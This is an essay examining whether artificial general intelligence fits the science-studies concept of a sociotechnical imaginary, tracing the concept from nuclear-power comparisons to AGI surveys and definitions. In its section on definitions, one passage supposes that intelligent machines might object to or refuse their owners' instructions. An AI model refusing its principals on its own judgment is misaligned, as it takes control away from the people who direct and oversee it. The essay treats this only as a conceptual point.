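# AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary

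## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a good future that institutions back and that its holders expect science and technology to deliver. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009, in a study of why the United States and South Korea viewed nuclear power so differently. Other scholars have since applied it to energy, medicine, farming, smart cities and artificial intelligence.

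Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a natural candidate for the same treatment. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018), though other people define it differently. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's restatement of the company's principles, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. Euronews took this as a sign that AGI now matters less to OpenAI (*OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*, 2026). The charter's definition is still the most convenient one to use.

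Social scientists use the noun "imaginary" for a shared picture of how the world is or ought to be. The noun leaves open whether the thing in the picture is real, unlike the everyday adjective, which describes things that do not exist, such as a child's imaginary friend. Nerlich and Morris (2015), in *Imagining imaginaries*, admit that the noun is jargon and grates on newcomers.

### Science and technology studies and co-production

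Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how science and technology and the societies around them shape each other. In much of its best-known work, scholars followed researchers into laboratories and clinics to see how they settle on a scientific claim or a design. The concept of a sociotechnical imaginary grew from a research proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, in which Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling complained that the field had paid less attention to how governments, political parties and publics promote or refuse a technology. They proposed a two-year study, from July 2007 to June 2009, comparing the United States, South Korea and Germany on nuclear power, stem cells and nanotechnology.

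Jasanoff could build on her more general idea of co-production, which holds that people make their knowledge of the world and the order of their society together, and that each depends on the other. Surveys of the "public understanding of science" are an example. The social scientists who began this research in the early 1970s set out to measure public attitudes toward science and technology. Later they focused increasingly on how much ordinary people knew about scientific facts and methods, and by that measure the public looked badly deficient. Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Resources*, a guide from Jasanoff's own group, argues that the surveyors were also picturing the kind of citizen that a state reliant on science needs. Data about the public and a view of whose opinion counts therefore developed together. Ideas about knowledge and authority also shifted together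 after the "mad cow" scare of the 1990s had damaged trust in official experts, when a House of Lords report of 2000 rejected the picture of an ignorant public and argued that citizens could help define what science is for.

Science and society can always be arranged in many ways, but only a few win support. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, partly attributes this to imaginaries, which are shared visions of the future. These visions help politicians justify new spending on research, and the results then help the same politicians look like good stewards of the public interest.

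The 2007 proposal includes a case where the vision is easy to see because the science had collapsed. Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean cloning researcher, had fabricated results that he published in *Science* and had broken ethical rules in his research. After this was exposed, a poll found that nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance, provided it really had the home-grown technique for producing early human embryos by cloning. Jasanoff and colleagues thought foreign observers were too quick to attribute this to nationalism. On their reading, South Koreans had understood the ethics well and had weighed them against the country's technological and economic future. Germans and Americans were also arguing about their nation's character when they argued about stem cells, but with different hopes and fears.

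### The founding case: nuclear power in two countries

In the proposal, imaginaries are "imagined forms of social life and social order" that center on carrying out innovative scientific or technological projects. The 2009 article kept the core of that wording and tied it to nations. It defined an imaginary as a collectively imagined way of living together that is reflected in the projects people's own country designs and completes. Such a vision is both descriptive and prescriptive, because its holders believe that their country can reach the future they imagine and that it ought to.

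*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) begins with the observation that Americans and South Koreans had each long imagined nuclear power and nationhood together, but in very different ways.

In the United States, nuclear technology began as a weapon. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953 promoted peaceful uses alongside the military one. The American state then presented itself as a responsible regulator, and its central promise was to contain a technology that might get out of control. It relied heavily on law to do this. Owners of nuclear plants had to carry insurance, which by the early 2000s had risen to $300 million for each site. *Containing the Atom* cites four Supreme Court rulings from 1978 and 1983 that left the expert regulator to judge how dangerous nuclear power was. The justices upheld a cap on the industry's liability,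 stopped lower courts from imposing extra procedures on the regulator, excused it from weighing the psychological harm that neighbors feared from a restart at Three Mile Island, and let stand its assumption that buried waste would not leak.

South Korea imported the idea of the peaceful atom, but its dominant vision became "atoms for development". Syngman Rhee, the country's first president, spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956, though a physicist in the early nuclear program recalled Rhee asking him a year later whether atomic bombs were feasible. The theme of development went back at least to January 1947, when a leading newspaper was printing columns on the "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Park Chung Hee, the military ruler of the 1960s and 1970s, took up the theme in speeches, and his authoritarian constitution of 1972 contained a new article calling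 for science and technology to serve the growth of the national economy. The danger of the atom had a much smaller place in this vision. In 1975 a South Korean nuclear operator's liability for an accident was capped at 3 billion won, or $6.2 million. The government raised the cap to 50 billion won in 2001, which was still a small fraction of the American total of $10 billion.

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. For Americans, an accident of this kind broke the promise on which their government had staked its authority, and years of tighter regulation and litigation followed. South Korean newspapers also ran articles on reactor safety in the first days of April 1979, but the country kept building reactors. It had one commercial reactor operating at the time and twenty by 2009.

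South Koreans did protest against nuclear power, especially after the dictatorship ended. In 1988 the safety of two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang became a major issue in the National Assembly, and the science ministry responded by inviting experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check the design. After unrest on Anmyŏn Island over nuclear facilities, the government founded an organization in 1992 to calm public fears. When it later needed a site for nuclear waste, it responded to protest about danger with an offer of regional development: $300 million, a yearly fee of $8.5 million and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. Even many activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathized with those who did, welcomed a plan to supply North Korea with reactors of South Korean design, because they expected it to ease tension and hardship on the peninsula.

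Factors other than the two visions could explain what happened in each country. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, largely because of cost and slowing demand for electricity. In South Korea, a military government could suppress objections for most of the period. Jasanoff and Kim partly answer the point about dictatorship by citing historians who found a good deal of spontaneous popular consent under Park. That makes it harder to treat "atoms for development" as mere propaganda, but it doesn't show how many reactors South Korea would have built under a different vision.

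One feature of the case is easy to overlook. Nuclear power was real. Reactors ran in both countries and fed electricity into the grid while officials and citizens argued about what they meant. From its first use, then, the concept covered a working technology, and scholars never reserved it for machines that do not exist. (This is in keeping with symmetry, the STS rule that true and false beliefs call for the same kinds of explanation.)

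### The 2015 definition, clause by clause

In 2015 Jasanoff and Kim edited *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a book of case studies, and Jasanoff rewrote the definition in its introduction. She defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Behind such a vision are "shared understandings" of how people should live together, and of a "social order" that is "attainable" through scientific and technological progress and that supports such progress in return.

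The largest change was in who could hold a sociotechnical imaginary. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, notes that the new version extends beyond nation-states to companies, social movements and professional societies. Without that change, the concept would fit AGI awkwardly, because a company wrote the charter's definition of AGI. Researchers were slower to look beyond the nation-state. Matthew Paskins, reviewing the book for the British Society for Literature and Science, found that most of its chapters still followed national lines, though one dealt with a company's vision of a genetically modified crop.

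A vision can meet some parts of the definition and not others, so a researcher needs evidence for each part.

To show that a vision is "collectively held", a researcher needs evidence that people other than its originators have taken it up, though not necessarily for the same reasons. One chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015) concerns the plan of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, for a new South Africa. Bíró (2017) recounts in a review of the book that workers, industrialists and politicians all sought to join that vision, for different and sometimes contradictory purposes. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, picks out Jasanoff's phrase "communally adopted" and asks how collective is collective enough. The definition sets no minimum number of people, so two careful scholars could disagree about whether the same vision qualifies.

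"Institutionally stabilized" is easier to check, because institutions leave written records. Laws, budgets, agencies and contracts all count as evidence, and the best evidence is a commitment that outlasts the people who made it. Park's constitutional article is a good example, and so are the American liability rules, which Congress amended repeatedly over half a century but did not abandon. A speech would not qualify if no ministry or company turned it into a rule or a budget line.

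Performance means acting out the future in front of an audience, so a confidential strategy memo would fail this part of the test however many executives believed in it. Eisenhower performed at the United Nations, and John F. Kennedy did so when he told Congress in 1961 that Americans would land on the moon within the decade. Companies perform in advertisements such as Apple's 1984 Macintosh commercial, which the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society lists as an example. The audience can perform too. When officials opened a telecenter (a public computer center) in Rwanda, schoolchildren sang and put on a comic sketch they had written about how computers would change their lives.

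Because an imaginary is a vision of "desirable futures", identifying one requires evidence that its holders think it good, and some account of whom it is good for. A prediction about the price of solar panels is not an imaginary if it makes no claim about what ought to happen. Imaginaries can also involve fear. American and European leaders have regularly paired a promised future with a "negative imaginary" of crisis or of falling behind other nations, which makes the promise more urgent. A later paper, *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability* (Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2021), refers to futures that are desirable "or resisted".

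The definition also requires a "social order", so a researcher has to find a picture of society in the talk about technology: who decides, who benefits, who must be protected and who can be left out. The American nuclear vision included a watchful state and a public that relied on it, and the South Korean one included a poor nation catching up. A product roadmap without such a picture would not qualify, although roadmaps often turn out to have one on closer reading.

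The last part of the definition requires both that science bring the good society within reach and that this society support science. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, included both ideas in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Publicly funded research would bring the nation power and progress, and in return the nation would give scientists steady funding and let them set their own agenda. The society must also be "attainable", so a novelist's utopia does not count unless people start to treat it as something they could build.

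Paskins objects to this part of the definition because the belief that advances in science lead to a better social order is a product of particular historical conditions, and not everyone shares it. Jasanoff and Kim took the word "imaginary" partly from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who used it for assumptions so deep that they fix what people in a given age can imagine at all. Paskins found little sign of whether Jasanoff and Kim think sociotechnical imaginaries are that deep. The answer matters in practice because people can argue about a vision of the future and drop it if they hold it as a position, whereas a background assumption is much harder even to notice.

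### What does not count as an imaginary

Jasanoff's group also distinguishes imaginaries from three related concepts. A policy agenda, the list of problems that officials mean to deal with, is more explicit than an imaginary, more tied to single issues, and easier to hold someone accountable for. A master narrative is a grand story that a society tells about itself, and it draws on historical memory, whereas an imaginary is mainly about the future. A media package consists mostly of the images and catchphrases that journalists use to present an issue, while imaginaries often involve the use of state power and the management of dissent.

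A small dispute in *Containing the Atom* shows how imaginaries differ from media packages. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani had studied media coverage of nuclear power and found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in it, over a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim call that observation misleading. They argue that the link between reactors and bombs can affect how people think without appearing in print, and they report that a Google image search turned up some 40,800 mushroom clouds. The general point is reasonable, but the search is weak evidence for it, since the contents of the web around 2009 reveal little about what Americans associated with reactors thirty years before. This is a standing difficulty with the concept, because if part of an imaginary is tacit, a scholar who expects to find one has a lot of freedom in finding it.

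The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* says that an individual cannot have an imaginary in the intended sense. A persuasive individual's vision becomes one only when it takes hold in other minds and "people start working to convert what is imagined into actuality". Both conditions are necessary, because millions of people can enjoy a film about the future without trying to bring it about. The FAQ adds that people who lead institutions or movements are especially well placed to turn a vision into an imaginary. Rhodes is the standard example. His personal and racist scheme, built on mining, agriculture and the physical separation of people by race, ended up supplying much of the infrastructure of the twentieth-century racist state.

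### The four phases

In the closing chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff proposes that imaginaries tend to go through four phases: origin, embedding, resistance and extension. A vision starts among a small, usually elite group. It becomes embedded when its holders attach it to tangible things, such as buildings, machines and laws, and to cultural goods. People who would lose by it, or who want a different future, often resist it. It extends when its holders carry it, in some stable form, to new places and groups.

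The nuclear case fits these phases fairly well. Eisenhower and his advisers originated the idea of the peaceful atom; reactors, insurance rules and court judgments embedded it; the anti-nuclear movement resisted it. The idea changed as it was extended to other countries. Jasanoff holds that an imaginary has to be embedded afresh in each new place before it can "take root and flourish in new soil". Soon after the 1956 exhibition in Seoul, the American promise of peace under careful control became a South Korean promise of national growth. A vision's content is therefore likely to change as it moves from one country to another, or from a company to a government, even where the vocabulary stays the same.

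Jasanoff offers the phases as a summary of what the book's chapters have in common. Visions don't always go through all of them, or in the same order. Resistance can begin before a vision is embedded in anything, and some visions never spread beyond the group that thought of them.

### How researchers study imaginaries

Researchers study sociotechnical imaginaries with the ordinary qualitative methods of STS. *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, begins with discourse, meaning speeches, hearings, court opinions and policy reports. These are the easiest sources to get, but they tend to reflect the views of elites. Images, films and advertisements can be better evidence for companies and popular movements, many of which publish no official record. Interviews and long periods of observation reveal assumptions that nobody writes down. Public controversies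 are especially useful for finding out what less powerful people imagine, because conflict prompts them to speak publicly. Fiction matters when it enters political debate, as *Frankenstein* did when opponents of genetically modified crops began to talk of "Frankenfoods".

No single method is enough to study a sociotechnical imaginary. Researchers who use only official documents, for example, will tend to conclude that everybody holds the official vision. The STEPS Centre, a research center on sustainability and development, advises researchers to check several kinds of evidence against one another, and to ask each time who and what the vision includes or leaves out. It concedes that this is slow and expensive, and that the imaginaries of the weak may be harder to reach than those of the strong.

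Comparison is the most important method for studying imaginaries. People who share a vision mostly cannot see it, because to them it is just how things are. An American who reads only American documents may well conclude that nuclear power is by nature a problem of containing risk. The South Korean documents show that another country could treat the same technology mainly as a way to grow. Comparisons over time and between groups within one country work in a similar way.

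Beck and colleagues later extended the nuclear comparison to Germany, India and Britain. Britain and Germany are rich democracies with much in common, and both governments set out to cut carbon emissions from electricity, but Britain planned a nuclear revival while Germany turned to renewables. According to Beck and colleagues, German critics attacked expert risk assessments as inaccessible, and political mobilization and legislation settled the matter. The British argued about sites and subsidies, while the cabinet made the decisions and the government worked to keep an industrial base with military uses. Beck and colleagues suspect that the deeper difference lies in what citizens and the state expect of each other.

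Beck and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a cause. According to the Harvard guidance, the purpose of interpretive comparison is to bring out meanings that people take for granted, including the meaning of "nation", and it need not aim at causal links that hold across cases. Beck and colleagues also warn against reading their comparison as a list of national characters, because any country contains several imaginaries, and its official documents express only the one that has been dominant so far.

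## Whether AGI fits the definition

Carrigan doubts that scholars who compare imaginaries are always comparing the same kind of thing, because a vision can meet some parts of Jasanoff's definition and not others. A vision with many believers may have no institutions behind it, for example, and strong institutions may support a vision that few people believe in. For AGI, it makes sense to assess each part of the definition separately and specify which group of people is meant each time, because the staff of an AI company may hold a vision that most of their fellow citizens do not.

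### Who holds the vision

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its own staff and American adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were to judge only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

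Over half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work, compared with only 5 percent of American workers.

The figure of 39 percent is probably a little too high. Park (2026), in the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and that half of them answered about 2030. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 percent chose "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to between 31 and 34 percent. The 1,334 members of staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. Public opinion may also be changing, since the figure rose from 39 to 44 percent when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September.

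A third of American adults is still a lot of people, but they expect a capability, which is less than holding a vision. They were not asked about AGI, or whether they would welcome it. Most of them also aren't working to bring it about, as the holders of an imaginary must. Anthropic's staff are working to bring it about, because building very capable AI is their job.

Their near-unanimity comes partly from recruitment, since people who already believed in rapid progress were presumably more likely to apply to Anthropic, and partly from the company's leaders, who keep talking about the future to those who join. The Washington Post, as Slashdot quoted it in *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), describes how the chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario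 Vision Quests". This does not disqualify the vision, because recruitment and speeches are ordinary ways for a vision to spread beyond its originators. But the 91 percent figure comes from one company and may not hold for AI researchers in general.

The gap between insiders and the public predates these surveys and extends beyond one company. In August 2024, researchers for Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults and a separate sample of AI experts, and found that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions.

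Many Americans, however, seem to imagine a slower and smaller version of the insiders' future. Among both American workers and Anthropic's staff, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups probably differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labor market. The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median growth implied for 2030 was 17.1 percent a year for the staff and 5.4 percent for the public, which is still roughly twice the growth that Americans are used to.

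### What people mean by "AGI"

People who say they are working toward AGI may have different things in mind. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts published definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices made in writing them. It treats intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes it and rates it as good. Any definition of AGI therefore contains a view about which abilities are worth having, whether or not its writer intended that.

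OpenAI's charter measures AGI by economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a machine could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring the share of human jobs that programs could do acceptably. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did not rely on economic value alone, because people also value things that are hard to price. Under their approach, a system that wrote superb poetry but failed Suleyman and Bhaskar's test could still get some credit.

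Another dispute is whether AGI must be able to perform physical tasks. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee, and several later writers included this test in their definitions. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of theirs, so a program that only reads and writes could count as AGI under their definition but would fail Wozniak's test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this exclusion puzzling, since testing whether a robot has made coffee is no harder than testing most mental skills.

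There is more agreement on the word "general". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about systems with broad, human-level abilities. Most people who use the term still think breadth is essential. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about advanced AI, denies that a machine needs general intelligence to match or outclass humans. He also considers comparing machines with the combined intellect of all humanity, whereas most researchers test one system at a time.

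These differences can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same machines. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that existing language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the field, considers arithmetic and logic necessary for AGI, so he saw the same weaknesses as a reason to deny that it had arrived.

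The disagreement with the largest consequences for society may be over whether intelligence includes judging goals. In a widely used definition, Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals in many different environments, whatever the goals are. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could also include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that is intelligent in that sense might object to its instructions, and a country full of machines that could refuse would be very different from one whose machines did whatever their owners wanted.

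On one reading, AGI is several visions rather than one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write of "fractured worldviews" and warn skeptics against treating the idea they attack as more uniform than it is. If AGI is only a shared name for incompatible futures, it does not meet the requirement of "shared understandings".

Another reading is that the vagueness is useful because it lets people who want different things pursue AGI together. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio comes close to this in his essay *Artificial General Imaginaries*. He reports that in several design workshops he has joined, where small groups try to invent technology for a practical problem, someone always proposes AGI as the solution. The group then drops the problem and debates machine consciousness. Salvaggio calls AGI a "thought-terminating cliché" and compares it to the slogans that Soviet grocers hung in their windows.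 A company that names AGI as its end goal can use this "shared goal" to justify its decisions and avoid a messier discussion of what its technology is for and who gets to decide.

This only partly supports the second reading. Salvaggio describes how a word can end a conversation but doesn't show that it holds a coalition together, and his evidence is a handful of workshops he happened to attend. He would also object to the idea that the public shares the vision, because he thinks dreams of AGI reach everyone else from executives and rich backers. Still, his story is mild evidence that the vision had spread, since the people who brought up AGI at the workshops were often members of the public or officials with no training in design.

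Jasanoff's book gives some support to the more tolerant reading. It counts Cecil Rhodes's scheme for South Africa as an imaginary even though the scheme's supporters had contradictory purposes. Hendriks and colleagues also hold that an imaginary need not be a unified set of values and ideas. To decide between the readings for AGI, a researcher would have to study what people do as well as what they write. If vagueness is holding a coalition together, people with incompatible definitions should keep funding, hiring and citing one another, and they should quarrel mainly when a contract or a law depends on whether AGI has arrived. If there are several visions, the people who hold them should be building different things and competing for support. A taxonomy of definitions can't settle this, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard many of the differences as matters of emphasis. The definitions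 have a small common core, the idea of a machine that rivals people at most of what the speaker takes intelligence to be.

Jasanoff's definition requires a shared understanding of social life and social order, which people can have without agreeing on a technical specification. Technical agreement doesn't guarantee that understanding either. American and South Korean engineers agreed about what a reactor was, while their countries imagined different societies around it. For AGI, a dispute about the machine is often also a dispute about society, because it involves which work counts and whether machines should obey.

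The strongest evidence that the social part is missing comes from a developer. In the introduction to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a collection of interviews with Claude users, Anthropic complains that public discussion of AI stays abstract and says that "what's largely missing" is a vision of AI going well that starts from the concrete hopes of the people who use it. Individual writers have described societies with AGI in detail, but it is hard to argue that a shared vision already exists when one of the leading companies says it is still looking for one.

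### Whether a feared future can be desirable

Many people who work on AGI are afraid of it. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity". It is now a public company worth $1 trillion. This fear looks like a problem for a definition that mentions only "desirable futures".

Since at least 2015, STS scholars have had a definition of sociotechnical imaginaries that covers resistance to undesirable futures as well as the pursuit of desirable ones. *Capturing the invisible* (Rudek, 2021), a critical review of research on energy imaginaries, quotes a passage in which Jasanoff and Kim restate their definition and add in parentheses "or of resistance against the undesirable".

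In the founding case of a sociotechnical imaginary, American officials promised to contain the atom. That promise was largely about danger, but the officials wanted a society that had nuclear power and was safe from it. People at AI companies who fear AGI mostly want something similar, a future in which AGI arrives under control and benefits people. Their fear is part of the vision because it explains why they think careful people should build AGI. Someone who wants nobody to build it has a different desirable future, and so a rival vision.

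The parenthesis also makes the definition very broad. If futures that people want and futures that people resist both qualify, the word "desirable" excludes almost nothing except futures that nobody cares about. A stricter rule would always require the holders to say what society they want. The AI companies can do that, at least in outline. A person who is sure of a catastrophe and has no idea what to do about it can't, and it would be odd to say that this person holds a sociotechnical imaginary.

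Members of the public are more divided, often within themselves. For Anthropic's Public Record survey, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Forty-eight percent ranked curing disease among their top hopes for AI, and 64 percent feared that AI would eliminate jobs. In the interviews with Claude users, which covered 159 countries, hope and alarm tended to occur in the same person. An Israeli lawyer, for instance, saved time by having AI review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read them without help. These interviewees had chosen to use Claude and to talk to an AI interviewer, so they are probably friendlier to AI than most people.

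Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that Americans were willing to use AI for daily chores but persistently worried about its effects on society. They feared that it would erode basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it. The contrast with insiders' optimism was like "night and day". In the 2024 surveys, both the public and the experts wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. This agreement about how to govern the technology is weak evidence of a shared wish for AGI.

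All of these polls were about AI in general, so they show only roughly what people would think of AGI. They do suggest that many Americans want some of the things AGI is supposed to bring, especially cures, but not the rest.

### Performance, institutions and science

The vision is clearly "publicly performed". OpenAI published its charter, and the heads of AI companies describe the future in essays, interviews and testimony. Amodei's published essays count as public performance, but his memos to his staff do not.

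Whether AGI is "institutionally stabilized" depends partly on what has to remain stable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the goal of matching human intelligence back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name. The companies that have written AGI into their missions are much younger, and nobody can yet say whether their commitment will outlast their founders, as the American liability rules for nuclear plants outlasted the politicians who drafted them. OpenAI's 2026 principles keep the mission but omit the definition of AGI, which suggests that the commitment to the word has been more stable than its meaning.

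Technical standards could stabilize the vision even without a law. Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for grading self-driving cars. The society presented its scale as an aid to clear communication. Debbie Hopkins and Tim Schwanen, who study transport, argue that it also promoted a single, expert-led picture of the future of travel, in which cars become steadily more automated. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that a common scale for AGI might do the same. Once organizations plan their work around a measure, people stop noticing that someone chose it. The worry is reasonable, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer no case in which this has happened with AGI.

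The last part of the definition, about science and technology, is in one respect the easiest for AGI to meet, since nobody expects to reach AGI by any other means. The vision also gives science a very high place. Salvaggio quotes a leading OpenAI researcher who tweeted that people would one day see that "the sole purpose of science was to build AGI". But Vannevar Bush's bargain, in which the nation supports scientists and gets progress in return, fits less well. In many versions of the AGI future, machines make the discoveries, so it is less clear what society would owe human scientists or why it should keep training them.

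### Two rival labels

Two other concepts from STS might fit AGI better. One is the vanguard vision, which Stephen Hilgartner introduced in a 2015 study of synthetic biology. The leaders of that field wanted to make living things as easy to design as machines, for example by assembling them from standard genetic parts. They were a small group who presented themselves as seeing further than others, and they worked deliberately toward a future that the wider society had not yet accepted. In Hilgartner's terms, such a vision may become a sociotechnical imaginary if a larger collective, such as a nation, adopts it.

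Wider society may never adopt a vision that experts support. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study in Sweden by Kirstine Lund Christiansen and Wim Carton of "negative emissions" technologies, which would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the idea, and parts of it had become quite settled in policy. But it had not caught on with the wider society, and Christiansen and Carton concluded that it was still an emerging vision. AGI looks similar in the American surveys, where the people who build AI believe in it firmly and people outside the field believe in it much less.

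The label's main difficulty is that it suggests outsiders. The group that believes most firmly in AGI is small, but it includes the management of some of the world's most valuable companies. These managers can start building the future they imagine without first persuading the public, which a few professors of synthetic biology could not have done on nearly the same scale.

The other rival concept is the expectation, which comes from the sociology of expectations. Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations in 2006 as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". They wrote "real-time" because they are interested in the effects such statements have now. People use them to attract attention, justify investment and coordinate different organizations. An expectation can be narrow, and it need not contain any idea of a good society.

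Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference between expectations and imaginaries with Uli Meyer's research on "Industry 4.0", a German program for connecting factories to digital networks. Trade associations promised their member companies benefits such as more efficient production, and the companies used these expectations to justify buying particular equipment. The program also involved a picture of Germany's future as an industrial nation, which was closer to an imaginary and made the associations' promises more convincing.

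### One sentence under three concepts

The differences are easier to see with an example. Suppose that someone says, "AGI will arrive by 2030 and cure most diseases."

A researcher who treats the sentence as an expectation will focus on the date and the promised capability, then find out who acts on them. A fund manager might buy shares in a chipmaker, a student might choose machine learning over medicine, and a drug company might postpone a slow and costly research program. These effects would be real even if the sentence turned out to be false. If 2030 approached and AGI still seemed far off, the researcher would watch whether the speaker moved the date or redefined "AGI", which is fairly easy to do because so many definitions are available.

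A researcher interested in vanguard visions cares a great deal about who is speaking. When the head of an AI company says the sentence, it is part of an effort to win over people who are not yet convinced. The researcher will study what special knowledge the speaker claims, which audiences resist, and how far the belief has spread beyond the company. The difference between 91 and 39 percent on Nobel-level discoveries is a rough measure of how far the belief still has to spread. If a retired teacher with no connection to AI posted the same sentence online, it would not be a vanguard vision, though it might be a sign that one was spreading.

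A researcher looking for an imaginary will ask what the sentence presupposes about society. It presents disease as a problem that enough intelligence can solve, which fits some cancers better than it fits illnesses that persist because people lack clean water or cannot pay for existing drugs. It doesn't specify who would test the cures, who would own them or whether everyone would get them. The researcher therefore has to look for a picture of society in the speaker's other statements, and in budgets, laws and company charters. If there isn't one, the sentence is just a prediction. Jasanoff warned, in a passage that Carrigan quotes, against promoting "any and every act of projection or prediction" to an imaginary.

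The three concepts are compatible, and a thorough study of AGI could use them all, but they require different evidence. Share prices and research budgets can show that an expectation is having an effect, but not that a nation shares a vision of how to live.

### Whether the concept is too elastic

If scholars can find a sociotechnical imaginary wherever they look, as a skeptic might suspect, then finding one in AGI would mean little. The concept's wide use gives this suspicion some support. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications up to the end of 2021 that cited the two founding works by Jasanoff and Kim. They narrowed these to 612 articles that looked relevant, then excluded half, many of which mentioned the concept only in passing. The remaining 306 articles appeared in 150 journals, 105 of which had published just one. The articles' subjects included border control, cattle breeding,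 driverless cities and the freezing of ovarian tissue.

Hendriks and colleagues mostly welcome this spread, and they credit geographers and other newcomers with improving the concept. They also see a risk that scholars will apply it repeatedly without much thought and lose touch with the theory behind it. Their search ended almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the review offers little evidence about how well the concept applies to the current AI boom. Fewer than ten of the 306 papers studied imaginaries of the past. Because scholars have mostly examined visions that were still current, they have little basis for judging whether a current vision such as AGI is a lasting imaginary or a fashion.

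Rudek reviewed 135 abstracts and then 43 articles on energy in more detail, and he found the concept "difficult to capture". He starts from the STS scholar Sergio Sismondo's demand that a concept be stable if it is to be useful. Rudek takes this to mean that researchers should be consistent about what they are studying, how and why, even if the definition changes. He also complains that the 2015 definition does not explain how a vision becomes collective, how to measure its effects, or why one imaginary comes to dominate while another remains an alternative.

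Carrigan's objection to the word "communal" is more fundamental. He asks how communal adoption differs from many individuals influencing one another until they agree. He suspects that it doesn't, and that scholars call a vision communal because it has spread, when they should explain why it spread. He also thinks that Jasanoff allows for competition between imaginaries but overlooks competition within them, although he invites readers to correct him if he has missed something in her work.

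The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society replies to the general charge in its guide, arguing that successful concepts are nearly always elastic. "Democracy," for example, meant one thing in ancient Athens, another when Americans adopted their constitution in 1787, and another after American women won the vote in 1920. The Program adds that good concepts also have boundaries, which scholars learn by reading widely and by practice. It advises them to look for imaginaries when a technology is emerging, contested, or settling down.

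This is a fair defense of using one concept for both reactors and ovaries. It is less convincing about boundaries, because almost any technology is emerging, contested or settling down at any given time. Hendriks and colleagues have a better reply to Carrigan's point about internal conflict. They recommend treating imaginaries as tools for description rather than as fixed things, and leaving open who belongs to the collective. This lets scholars describe a vision whose holders disagree, as the holders of the AGI vision do. Nobody seems to have answered the objection about circularity. Scholars can reduce the problem by looking for separate evidence of how a vision spread, such as hiring, speeches or investment, before calling it communal.

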